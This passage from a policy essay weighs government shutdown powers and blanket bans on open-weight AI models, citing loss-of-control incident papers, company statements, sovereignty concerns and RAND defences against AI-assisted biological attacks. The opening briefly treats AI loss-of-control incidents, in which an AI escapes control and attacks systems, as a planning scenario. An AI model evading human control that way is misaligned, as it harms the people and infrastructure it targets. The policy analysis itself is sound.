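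*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. When it would be impossible, the paper recommends investing immediately in resilience, so that an AI has fewer systems to attack. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends better security for model weights, among other measures. Better security could matter a great deal for closed models, but it doesn't help with weights that a developer has already published.

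### The case against restriction

In late July 2026, Anthropic and Nvidia both publicly opposed blanket bans on open-weight models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Nvidia and others published an open letter on 24 July, after Kimi K3 alarmed officials in Washington. Anthropic didn't sign it, but its CEO, Dario Amodei, published his own statement three days later, according to *KI-Hammer bei Anthropic* (2026).

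The two companies have opposite commercial interests, so their agreement is some evidence that a blanket ban is a poor policy. The evidence is weaker because critics had recently accused Anthropic of wanting a ban, which may have given it a reason to oppose one publicly.

Amodei accepts much of the argument about competition and research. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that he considers a model without dangerous capabilities a public good, because it costs nothing beyond the computing needed to run it and is useful to businesses, developers and researchers. Truth on the Market adds that a mix of open and proprietary models helps defensive tools spread. These are good reasons to restrict few models, but they don't show that a model which fails a serious test should be available to everyone.

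Sovereignty is a harder objection to answer. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned that if the United States could turn off its AI overnight, this would damage both the economies that build on American models and the companies that make them. A country that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it regardless of what the US or Chinese government decides. An effective international shutdown regime would take away that security, so governments outside the two leading countries may well refuse to join unless they get a say in its decisions.

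The other worry is that officials will abuse the power. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) consider it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified. The letter that led to the June suspension was not published, and according to National Law Review, nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules.

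Both supporters and opponents of shutdown bills can cite that episode. It shows that a government may give little explanation for a shutdown, and that officials can already improvise one using laws written for other purposes. Rejecting every shutdown bill would leave that power in place, without the triggers, reports and appeals that a good law could require. The AI Kill Switch Act would add such limits to orders issued under it, but it wouldn't prevent the Commerce Department from sending another letter like the earlier one.

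### Defences that work without a shutdown

Most of these measures may never become law. In RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 24 American experts assessed eleven kinds of legal and policy measure in early 2025. They doubted that most were feasible or desirable, and became more sceptical over three rounds of questions. The politics have changed since then. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September 2026 poll in which half of US adults said AI development should pause, but even with public support, a government can't stop a host it doesn't know about.

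RAND (2026) proposes nine measures against biological attacks that use AI. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and include safeguards for open models. One expands the screening of people who buy materials that could go into a biological weapon. Three are meant to deter attackers through early warning, better identification of those responsible and a rapid response to outbreaks. Two look for misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs between companies and governments.

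Screening buyers and responding quickly to outbreaks work the same way whether an attacker used a public service, a private copy or no AI at all. But monitoring model use depends on hosts that cooperate, and a private host of Kimi K3.1 Pro has no reason to report itself. A shutdown that pushed users from commercial services to private machines could leave the authorities with less to monitor.

RAND expects cutting off materials and information to work best against a lone individual with few resources. A well-funded group or a state can get around such barriers, so RAND places more emphasis on detection and on raising the cost of an attack in those cases. Shutting down commercial hosts has much the same limits. Some of the nine measures will take years to build, and several lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone.

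A shutdown can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face's investigators used GLM-5.2 after the July break-in, so an order stopping every host of the model that week would have disrupted their work unless they were running their own copy.
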